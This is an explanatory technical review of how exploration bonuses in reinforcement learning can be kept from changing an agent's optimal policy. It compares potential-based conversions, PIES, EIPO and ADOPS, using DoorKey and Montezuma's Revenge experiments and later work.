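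The agents with the potential did no better than agents with the task reward alone, and agents trained directly on the heuristic reward did better than both. In a second experiment, twelve graduate students each designed a reward for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Lee and colleagues averaged the middle half of the runs, on a scale where 1 is the performance with the engineers' original reward. The average was 0.44 with the students' rewards and 0.00 with the same rewards in potential form.

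Lee and colleagues' results show that rewriting a useful reward as a difference of potentials can remove most of its value for learning. They also conclude that the guarantee of policy invariance rarely holds in practice, but their results don't show this, because an agent that has failed to learn a task has not reached an optimal policy. They tested informative rewards rather than exploration bonuses, so the loss may be larger than it would be for a novelty bonus, but it resembles the slow D = 1 results in the easiest DoorKey setting.

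## How else can a bonus be kept from changing the best policy?

Three other methods aim to keep the best policy unchanged without cancelling the bonus. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES) fades the bonus out, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) adjusts its weight during training, and ADOPS changes it only for actions that are optimal under the task reward alone but would not be with the bonus, or vice versa.

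### Fading the bonus to zero

Behboudian and colleagues proposed PIES after finding the flaw in learned potentials. The agent learns its action values Q(s, a) from the task reward alone. As in the 2015 method, it also learns values Φ(s, a) from the negative of the expert's reward, but these never enter its own reward. They matter only when the agent picks an action, which is the one with the highest

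Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The minus sign turns Φ back into a preference for what the expert recommends. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the agent acts on the task reward alone, so even bad advice can't change which policy is best.

This guarantee holds for any advice, but it starts only when the fade ends. The agent then needs enough training left to unlearn bad habits. If it has not found the task reward by that point, it is no better off than an agent that never had a bonus.

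The right speed for the fade depends on how good the advice is. On their grid of four tiles, Behboudian and colleagues tried values of C from 5 to 50 and found that 5 worked best with the bad adviser and 50 with the good one. With these settings, the agent found the shortest path despite bad advice and learned a little faster with good advice. The gain from good advice was clearer on the 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task, where they tested only good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism, that a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice and stop using good advice too soon.

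Forbes and colleagues adapted PIES to exploration bonuses by multiplying the bonus by a coefficient ζ that falls from 1 to 0 over the first half of training. The scaled bonus is part of the reward, unlike the advice in the original PIES.

In DoorKey, the incentive to stall disappears before the bonus does. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the first wasted step on a fresh tile gains 0.0125ζ and loses 0.005, so stalling is no longer worthwhile once ζ is below 0.4. Detours over unvisited tiles gain twice as much per step and stop being worthwhile below 0.2. A designer who knew these thresholds could keep a small bonus permanently. PIES reduces the bonus to zero because designers usually don't know them.

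### Letting the task reward set the weight

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) replaces the fixed schedule with a constraint. Its method, EIPO, looks for the policy with the highest sum of task reward and bonus among those that earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone.

To enforce the condition, the program trains two policies. One learns from the task reward R only, and the other, the mixed policy, learns from

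(1 + w)R + F,

where w is an adjustable weight. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, the program raises w, and the bonus counts for less. If the mixed policy earns more, the program lowers w. The two policies take turns collecting data, and each turn lasts until the objective stops improving.

In a small navigation task, w fell for about the first half million steps, while the agent was still looking for the reward, and rose after about a million, once the agent had found it. In most Atari games w also rose over training, but in Carnival it fell towards the end, just as the score jumped, which could not have happened under a schedule that only fades the bonus.

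The main experiment covered 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method and game. Chen and colleagues measured the probability that one method outscores another, averaged over the games. This probability was 0.49 for plain RND against an agent with no bonus, so the bonus gave no overall advantage. For EIPO with RND, it was 0.65 against the agent with no bonus and 0.59 against RND with a linearly fading bonus. In the games where RND helps, EIPO's average score was close to that of the best RND variant, 436 against 427, and the uncertainty was far larger than the difference. EIPO's advantage therefore came mainly from avoiding harm in games where the bonus distracts the agent. With the curiosity module in place of RND, the gains were less consistent.

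EIPO does not guarantee an optimal policy. The best possible task return is unknown, so EIPO compares the mixed policy with the current task-only policy, which may be poor. If neither has found the goal, both earn zero, the condition holds, and the mixed policy can keep the agent watching the noisy television. EIPO also estimates each policy's return from data that the other policy collected, which is accurate only while the two behave similarly.

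### Safe bonuses that do not cancel

The ideal that EIPO approximates shows that a bonus need not cancel to be harmless. Forbes and colleagues prove this with a very simple example, a bonus equal to the task reward:

F = R.

The agent now trains on 2R. Every policy's return doubles, so the best policies stay the best.

This bonus is safe, but GRM cannot produce it. If a matching function could produce it, the bonus return from any step onwards would depend only on the outstanding debt, which the current action cannot change. Since the bonus return here equals the task return, no action could affect the task return either, which is false in any task worth learning.

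Like any sequence of bonuses, F = R can be written as a difference of potentials along an episode, but it fails the boundary condition that makes such a difference safe in general. It still leaves the best policy unchanged, so the condition is sufficient for policy invariance but not necessary. In DoorKey, converting this bonus with PBIM would also make it zero at every step, because F = R is zero until the last step and PBIM drops the last step's bonus.

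This is consistent with the converse in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, by which any added reward that is not potential-based leads the agent to a suboptimal policy in some decision process. The two results place different requirements on a bonus. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) spells out the older requirement, that a fixed F must preserve the optimal policies for every task reward R and every way the environment might respond to actions. F = R preserves them only because it changes whenever R does.

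Suppose a room has two goals at equal distance, and the task reward is 1 at the first and 0 at the second. A bonus of 1 at the first goal equals the task reward, so it doesn't change the best policy. If the designer keeps that bonus but changes the task reward to 0 at the first goal and 0.5 at the second, the agent will still go to the first goal, which is now the wrong one.

Jenner and colleagues also show that knowing part of the environment may not give the designer more safe bonuses to choose from. Suppose the designer knows which moves are impossible, for example because a grid has walls. Potential differences are still the only fixed rewards that are safe in every environment that fits this knowledge, as long as the agent might be able to choose between any two states that can follow the current one.

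Knowing the whole task does widen it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all the rewards that keep the same actions optimal in one known task. A new total reward R′ qualifies if there is a function Ψ such that

E[R′ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. Ψ serves as the optimal value function under the new reward. A designer can therefore penalise wrong actions as heavily as desired, or reward them a little, so long as they stay below the optimal ones. But this requires knowing which actions are optimal, which is what the agent is trying to learn. ADOPS uses the agent's own estimates instead.

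### Correcting one action at a time

Forbes and colleagues start from an agent with separate critics for the task reward and the bonus, as is common with RND. Write V_R(s) for the task value of a state under the current policy, Q_R(s, a) for the task value of an action, and V_F(s) for the bonus value of a state. The value of the action's bonus, once the agent has seen the next state s′, is F + γV_F(s′). The program then calculates

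Ω = [V_R(s) + V_F(s)] − [Q_R(s, a) + F + γV_F(s′)].

The first bracket is what the current policy earns on average from this state, counting both rewards. The second is what the chosen action earns. So Ω is how far the action falls short of the policy's average, and it is negative if the action does better.

The agent receives F + F₂, where the correction F₂ is

min(0, Ω − ε), if Q_R(s, a) < V_R(s)

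max(0, Ω), if Q_R(s, a) ≥ V_R(s)

and ε is a tiny positive number, 10⁻⁷ in the experiments. The first line applies to actions that are worse than the current policy on the task reward. They must stay worse once the bonus counts, so the program lowers the bonus if it would lift them to the average or above. The second line applies to actions that are at least as good on the task reward. They must stay at least as good, so the program raises the bonus if it would leave them below the average. Everywhere else the bonus passes through unchanged.

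In this example the agent chooses each of four actions equally often. The average task value and the average bonus value are both 0.4, so the policy's combined value is 0.8.

| Action | Task value | Bonus value | Sum | Correction | Corrected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 − ε | 0.8 − ε |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.8 |

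Action A is poor at the task, but its bonus would make it look better than average. Action D is the best at the task, but without a correction it would look worse than average because it earns no bonus. Actions B and C are already on the correct side of average.

In DoorKey, ADOPS lets an agent that stalls keep at least part of its bonus. Suppose the agent has just entered the tile next to the goal, its policy is to go straight there, and there is no bonus on the goal tile. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, turning on the spot has a task value of 0.995 instead of 1 and earns a bonus of 0.0125. Ω is 0.005 − 0.0125 = −0.0075, so the program lowers the bonus to just under the 0.005 that the agent loses by waiting. A bonus of 0.003 would have stayed the same.

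The method needs no later penalty, so episodes don't have to end. The bonus doesn't have to be future-agnostic either, so designers could use the method with the empowerment bonuses that PBIM and GRM exclude.

Forbes and colleagues also give an ideal version that uses the optimal task values and the highest bonus return available to a policy that is optimal for the task. They write that this version leaves the bonus F = R unchanged. That is true if each action has only one possible outcome. But if an optimal action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and then the episode ends, the program adds 0.5 after a reward of 0 and subtracts nothing after a reward of 1, so the average bonus rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Randomness can therefore make the bonus favour one optimal action over another. It can't make the bonus favour a worse action over an optimal one, because the rule keeps every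 outcome of a worse action below the policy's value and every outcome of an optimal action at or above it.

### Before the first reward

In a task with very sparse rewards, an agent may train for a long time without receiving any. If its task-value estimates are all zero, then Q_R = V_R = 0 for every action. Every action counts as at least as good as the policy, so only the second line of the rule applies, and the correction becomes

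max(0, V_F(s) − γV_F(s′) − F).

Actions with above-average bonus values keep their bonuses, and the rest get enough extra to reach the average, which makes them neutral. For example, if three equally likely actions have bonus values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.3. The corrected values are then 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, so the agent is still drawn to the third action.

ADOPS suits sparse rewards because it doesn't lower a bonus until the agent has evidence that the bonus conflicts with the task. It lowers bonuses only where the critic has learned that some actions lead to more task reward than others. PBIM and GRM instead subtract every bonus from the first episode onwards, whether or not it conflicts with the task.

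The attraction may not last, however, because in the proof V_F includes the corrections. Raising the first two actions lifts the average from 0.3 to 0.4, so the next corrections raise them to 0.4, and the average climbs towards 0.6, where all three actions are tied. Strict policy invariance requires this tie because every policy is optimal in a task without reward, but the agent then no longer has a reason to explore.

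The estimate can also get stuck too high. If the third action's bonus value later falls to 0.1, the rule raises it to 0.6 as well, and nothing brings the average back down. A new place worth 0.4 would then offer no advantage. Exact ties between task values are unlikely with a neural network, so this may seldom happen. Training the bonus critic on uncorrected bonuses would avoid the problem, but the proof would no longer apply as written.

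### What a stable policy has to be

ADOPS compares each action with the current policy, not with the best action. In the table, both C and D are better than the current policy on the task, so the rule keeps both at or above the average but doesn't rank them against each other. C ends up at 1.2 and D at 0.8, so the agent moves towards C, although D is better on the task.

Forbes and colleagues handle this in their proof by assuming that a learning algorithm never converges to an unstable policy. If two policies differ only in the action they choose in one state, the first is unstable when its action looks worse than the second's to an agent following the second policy, and no better than the second's to an agent following the first.

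Always choosing C fails the test. An agent that always chooses C has a combined value of 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, and the program raises D from 0.6 to 1.2, so the two tie. An agent that always chooses D has a combined value of 0.6, and the program lowers C from 1.2 to just under 0.6. Choosing D is therefore never worse than choosing C and is sometimes better. Forbes and colleagues argue that any competent algorithm tries small changes to its policy and would find this improvement.

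The improvement is extremely small, though. Suppose the agent chooses C 90% of the time and D 10% of the time. Its average task value is 0.51 and its average bonus value is 0.63, for a combined value of 1.14. The program lowers C to 1.14 − ε and raises D to 1.14. The difference is ε whatever the mixture of the two actions. With ε at 10⁻⁷, random variation in the rewards would normally hide it. ADOPS has removed a strong incentive to choose the worse action, but it has left the agent almost indifferent between the two. The proof works for any positive ε, so a designer could choose a larger one, but the penalties would then be larger when the critic is mistaken about which action is worse.

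The assumption also limits ADOPS to learners that compare actions while following one policy. The correction depends on the current policy, so there is no single shaped reward for comparing all policies. An agent that always chooses C receives a total of 1.2, and one that always chooses D receives 0.6, because neither triggers a correction for its own action. An evolutionary search that kept the policy with the highest total would therefore keep C. PBIM is safe for such a search because its bonuses sum to zero in every episode.

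Bahrpeyma's warning about potentials that depend on the learner's internals could apply to this correction too. Yet the survey reports that ADOPS preserves the original task's optimal policies if training ends at stable policies. The theorem therefore describes where learning can settle, without establishing that learning will get there.

### When the critic is wrong

The theorem uses exact values, while the program uses only the critics' estimates. Forbes and colleagues argue that if the estimation errors are bounded and the underlying algorithm converges, then in the worst case training with ADOPS has the same convergence properties as training without it. This argument is weak where the rule switches between its two lines, because a tiny error can move an action from one line to the other and change the correction by much more than the error.

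A small error in the task critic can decide whether novelty attracts the agent at all. Suppose the agent has found no reward yet, but its untrained critic predicts 0.01 in every state. If the program estimates Q_R as R + γV_R(s′), with γ = 0.99, every action has an estimated task value of 0.0099. This is below 0.01, so every action counts as worse than the policy, and the program cuts every above-average bonus to just below the average. If the critic instead predicts −0.01 everywhere, every action counts as better than the policy, and the above-average bonuses survive.

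A second kind of error appears after the first success. Suppose the known route to a small reward is worth 0.5, and an unexplored corridor leads to a much larger reward. The critic values the corridor at 0 because the agent has never reached the larger reward. If the corridor's bonus is worth 0.8 and the known route has none, the program lowers the bonus to just under 0.5. The agent then prefers the known route, though only by ε, whereas a plain bonus would have sent it down the corridor and corrected the critic's mistake.

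Forbes and colleagues note that the critics' estimates are much better late in training than early on, and they designed a variant for this reason. Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Explicit Shaping (ADOPES) gives the agent

F + ζF₂,

with ζ rising from 0 to 1 during training. The agent starts with the full, uncorrected bonus, just as under PIES. PIES then withdraws the bonus, whereas ADOPES phases in the correction, and the agent can go on receiving bonuses that don't conflict with the task. They also tested a version that starts with half the usual bonus, because PIES had done well early in training while its bonus was shrinking.

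ADOPES gives no guarantee until ζ reaches 1, and a partial correction can be too weak to change the agent's preference. In the DoorKey example, the bonus for turning next to the goal is 0.0125 − 0.0075ζ, which stays above the 0.005 the agent loses by waiting until ζ reaches 1. Under PIES, the incentive to stall is gone after 60% of the fade. ADOPES therefore needs the critic's estimates to be good by the time ζ reaches 1, with enough training left for the agent to unlearn stalling.

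## What happens in a long task with very sparse rewards?

In 2025, Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM, GRM, PIES and ADOPS on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. They used RND as the bonus and compared each method with unconverted RND. PBIM never scored a point, GRM and PIES ended below unconverted RND, and only the ADOPS methods ended above it.

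### Why the game calls for a bonus

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms, and some doors require a key. Burda and colleagues note that an agent acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves that room once every few million. An agent trained only on the RND bonus, without the game's score, found more than half of the rooms.

Learning algorithms without special exploration methods reliably reach about 2,500 points in this game, so Forbes and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe a bonus, in an extended abstract, as essential for obtaining any task reward consistently. But the average human scores 4,753 and Burda and colleagues' RND agents averaged 8,152, so an agent without a bonus misses most of the points available in the level. The score should therefore fall if a conversion weakens exploration.

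### The experiment

The agents trained with PPO and had separate critics for the task reward and the bonus. Episodes could last up to 4,500 steps, and the discount for the bonus was 0.99. Forbes and colleagues divided the task reward by 1,000 instead of clipping it. Each run lasted 30,000 iterations, which would be almost two billion frames in Burda and colleagues' setup.

| Method | Runs | Task reward compared with plain RND |
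|---|---|---|
| Plain RND | 20 | |
| PBIM, normalised | 1 | Never scored |
| PBIM, unnormalised | 1 | Never scored |
| GRM with D = 1, normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| GRM with D = 1, unnormalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| PIES | 20 | Lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher (no p-value given) |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |
| ADOPES with half the bonus | 20 | Higher (no p-value given) |

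Forbes and colleagues plot the scores as curves and give only p-values in the text. A p-value indicates how easily chance could produce a difference, not how large the difference is.

### A repayment of 10^19

At the last step of an N-step episode, PBIM subtracts the first step's bonus, multiplied by 1/γ^(N−1), from the reward. This factor grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

| Length of episode | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 | γ = 0.999 |
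|---|---|---|---|
| 36 steps | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 640 steps | 615 | 25 | 1.9 |
| 4,500 steps | 4.3 × 10^19 | 6.2 × 10^9 | 90 |

The factor was therefore 25 for the longest DoorKey episodes at γ = 0.995, and it is about 4 × 10^19 for the longest episodes in Montezuma's Revenge.

The penalty's growth is harmless in exact arithmetic because discounting cancels it. But in training, the penalty adds noise to the policy updates, and at this size the noise outweighs everything else in the update. A program that stores rewards as 32-bit floating-point numbers keeps about seven significant digits, so a task reward of 0.1 added to such a large penalty would be lost to rounding.

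The policy collapsed almost immediately. Its action probabilities saturated, with nearly all the probability on one action, and the agent stood still. Forbes and colleagues attribute this to the enormous final reward. The penalty probably fell first on the moves and jumps just before the agent died, which left standing still as the least penalized action. The agent could not easily recover, because the gradient that changes an action's probability shrinks to zero as that probability approaches 1, and an agent that always stands still collects no evidence about the alternatives.

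Subtracting the mean bonus doesn't solve the problem, because even if it removed 99% of the debt, a penalty on the order of 10^17 would remain. Both runs failed in the way this arithmetic predicts, so two runs are enough to establish that PBIM fails with these settings.

This doesn't show that PBIM must fail in every long task. With a bonus discount of 0.999, the factor for 4,500 steps would be only 90. In DoorKey at γ = 0.99, an agent that ran out of time faced a factor of 615, yet even agents trained with unnormalised PBIM and a small bonus learned to reach the goal. But a higher bonus discount lowered plain RND's scores in Burda and colleagues' tests, although agents with no task reward explored more rooms with it.

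### Short delays and a weak push

GRM with a fixed delay avoids the explosion because no bonus grows for more than D steps before it is subtracted. Forbes and colleagues chose D by testing a wide range of values with one run each. Shorter delays did consistently better, and D = 1 was best. They take this as further evidence that long delays make the subtracted bonuses explode.

That explains why very long delays fail, but not why short ones rank as they do. The table gives values calculated with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the λ used in Burda and colleagues' experiments.

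| Delay | Growth of a bonus before repayment | Debt under a steady bonus F | Share of a bonus that an untrained critic lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01F | 5% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 10.6F | 40% |
| 50 | 1.65 | 65F | 92% |
| 100 | 2.73 | 173F | 99% |
| 500 | 152 | 15,100F | Nearly 100% |

With a delay of D = 10, the amount subtracted to cancel each bonus is only 11% larger than the bonus itself. But the total still to be subtracted is more than ten times as large as with D = 1, and so is the noise it can add to the updates. This may be why short delays did better here, though with one run per value, luck could also explain part of the ranking. In DoorKey, D = 10 was the most consistent choice.

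GRM with D = 1 plausibly scored below plain RND because the conversion weakened the bonus too much. Even with an untrained critic, only 5% of the bonus gets through, and the agent needs the bonus to find the next room. The explosion can't explain the lower score, because with D = 1 the repayment is only 1% larger than the bonus.

If this is right, GRM's scores should be close to those of an agent with no bonus, but Forbes and colleagues compare the methods with RND and don't include an agent without a bonus. A larger bonus might restore the push to explore, since the cancellation holds at any scale. Making the bonus 20 times as large would bring the 5% back to the original strength, but it would also add noise.

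Forbes and colleagues also do not say whether they let the bonus return continue past "game over", as Burda and colleagues did. This probably matters little, because that choice hardly affected the average score of plain RND.

Normalised GRM did slightly worse than unnormalised GRM, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). Forbes and colleagues suggest that the unnormalised version biases the agent towards prolonging the episode, which does no harm in a game where the task reward is never negative. With a steady bonus F, each further step lowers the agent's reward by about 0.01F, while the step that ends the episode lowers it by 1.01F. An agent that has not yet learned that earlier bonuses are subtracted later would therefore try to stay alive. That is useful in Montezuma's Revenge but harmful in DoorKey, where the agent should finish quickly.

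### When the bonus fades

PIES did well at first. As its bonus neared zero halfway through training, its score dropped quickly and didn't recover in the remaining 15,000 iterations.

Forbes and colleagues conclude that PIES can either preserve the optimal policy or let the agent benefit from the bonus, but struggles to do both. The result fits this conclusion, though they report only one fading schedule. The drop suggests that the bonus was still helping to maintain the agents' behaviour after more than ten thousand iterations, because agents that had learned their routes securely from the task reward would have kept following them without it. Dividing the task reward by 1,000 may have contributed, since it reduced a 100-point reward to 0.1.

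ADOPES, which phases in corrections instead of withdrawing the bonus, had the highest final score. ADOPS, ADOPES and the version with half the bonus all beat PIES by statistically significant margins (p-values between 0.000002 and 0.00007), and they also beat GRM and PBIM.

### Was the bonus simply too large?

The advantage over plain RND is less certain, partly because the size of the bonus may explain some of it. During its first half, PIES is RND with a shrinking bonus, and Forbes and colleagues infer from its early success that the best bonus is probably smaller than the default. ADOPES with half the bonus learned faster than every other method, which supports this inference.

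The change in the task reward makes an oversized bonus more likely. Burda and colleagues chose the bonus weight for a game with clipped rewards, where 100 points count as 1. Forbes and colleagues kept that weight but divided the task reward by 1,000, so 100 points count as 0.1. Relative to a 100-point reward, the bonus was therefore ten times as large as in the original experiments, though the ratio is unchanged for a 1,000-point reward.

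ADOPS can lower a bonus that is too large, so it has an advantage over plain RND whenever the default size is badly chosen. This helps a designer who doesn't know the right size. But running plain RND with half the bonus might help as much, and the comparison doesn't include such an agent, so its results can't separate the value of correcting individual actions from the value of a smaller bonus.

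### How reliable are the differences?

Six of the methods have enough runs for a statistical comparison with plain RND. Each comparison could produce a spurious difference, so the standard Bonferroni correction for six comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0083. Normalised GRM just misses this threshold with a p-value of 0.009, and unnormalised GRM and ADOPES clearly miss it. The advantage of the ADOPS methods over PIES easily meets it.

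Burda and colleagues once averaged five runs of a setting in this game, later ran ten more, and found a large discrepancy. They attribute it mainly to discrete choices, such as whether an agent goes left or right from the first room, which produce many outliers, though they also mention small differences in the code. An average over 10 or 20 runs can depend heavily on how many agents happened to choose the better direction. Listing the score of every run would let readers check whether ADOPES improved most runs or only produced a few more outstanding ones.

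Forbes and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods are "effectively unsuitable" for complex tasks with long episodes that call for exploration. The arithmetic supports this for PBIM with a discount of 0.99 in any task of similar length. For GRM and PIES, the evidence comes from one game, one bonus and one research group, which also developed GRM and ADOPS. Still, the drawback of conversion looks considerable, since a method that had helped in DoorKey lowered the score in a game where exploration matters more.

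### Score is not a measure of fixation

The experiment measured how much task reward the agents collected, but not how much time they spent pursuing the bonus. The "dancing with skulls" that Burda and colleagues saw in this game may not lower an agent's score, so converting the bonus could stop the dancing without raising the score.

A higher score doesn't prove that ADOPES reduced fixation either, because better exploration or a better-sized bonus would also raise the score. More direct measures would be the number of steps an agent plays after its last task reward, or how often it returns to a skull or laser gate it has already passed. The number of rooms visited, which Burda and colleagues report, could also distinguish a loss of exploration from a loss of skill at collecting rewards.

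In one part of the game, the bonus would have to override the task reward. The first level has four keys and six doors, each door uses up a key, and the final room lies behind two doors. The agent must therefore leave two easier doors closed and forgo the immediate reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the RND bonus is too small to make up for that loss, so the agent rarely finds the solution. ADOPS would not help until the task critic had learned what lies behind the last doors, because until then ADOPS would lower any bonus that made saving a key look better than using it.

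### Later tests

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of PBIM, GRM or ADOPS, whether in games, robotics or language-model training. Bahrpeyma's August 2026 survey still cites sparse grid worlds as the setting where researchers had validated the conditions behind PBIM and GRM. But researchers have tested related ideas in several recent projects.

The closest evidence comes from *SLOPE* (2026), which studies agents that learn a model of their environment. It includes two potentials for comparison. One equals the model's prediction error, which is much like a D = 1 conversion of a curiosity bonus, and the other rewards varied behaviour. Both did significantly worse as the tasks became more complex, and the researchers conclude that agents in such tasks need rewards tied to progress. The comparison doesn't include the same bonuses without conversion,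 so the problem may be the bonuses themselves rather than the conversion.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* is more carefully designed, though it uses distance to a goal instead of novelty. The researchers fixed their conditions, measures and statistical tests before the runs, and trained ten agents per condition, 160 in all. On a grid with a strip of lava, agents learned faster when the potential was based on the length of the shortest walkable path. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit over the task reward alone and more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training.

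The deaths are linked to the zero potential at the end of an episode. These potentials are negative everywhere else, so any move that ends the episode gives a positive shaping reward. Halfway along the route, stepping into lava gives about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about +0.12. A normalised conversion can have the same effect early in training, because its last step gives a positive reward after an episode with unusually little novelty, even if the agent dies.

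*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts an exploration bonus for language-model training into potential form. The model writes several answers to each maths question, and the potential measures how much an answer differs from the others. The training algorithm, GRPO, has no critic. It gives each complete answer a single score and compares it with the group average.

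Hu and colleagues leave the potential at its ordinary value when the answer ends, so the bonuses sum to γ^T times the diversity of the finished answer, where T is its length. This is a discounted diversity bonus, which their theorem on policy invariance doesn't cover. If they had set the final potential to zero, as Grześ requires, the bonuses would have summed to zero for every answer. GRPO uses only the total, so training would have been the same as without the bonus.

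A separate rule protects the task by giving the bonus only to correct answers. A correct answer then always scores higher than a wrong one, but the model still has a reason to prefer unusual correct answers to ordinary ones. On tests outside mathematics, the model scored 3.2 points higher than one trained with GRPO alone. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose by 6.7 points. These gains are not evidence for converting bonuses into potential-based form, because this bonus remains in the total reward.

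Other recent work deliberately gives up strict invariance. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which trains language models to navigate websites, argues that practical methods trade the guarantee for rewards that are easier to learn from. In robotics, *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) mentions converting learned bonuses and notes that a trade-off between guarantees and performance persists. Its reward includes a progress term that doesn't cancel, and the paper compares it with ordinary PPO.

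*medR* (2026), a method for designing rewards in medical treatment, cites PBIM but raises a different objection, that policy invariance is worth having only if the task reward already describes the behaviour the designer wants. In medR, the task reward is based on whether the patient dies, and the researchers want the added reward to change which treatments look best.
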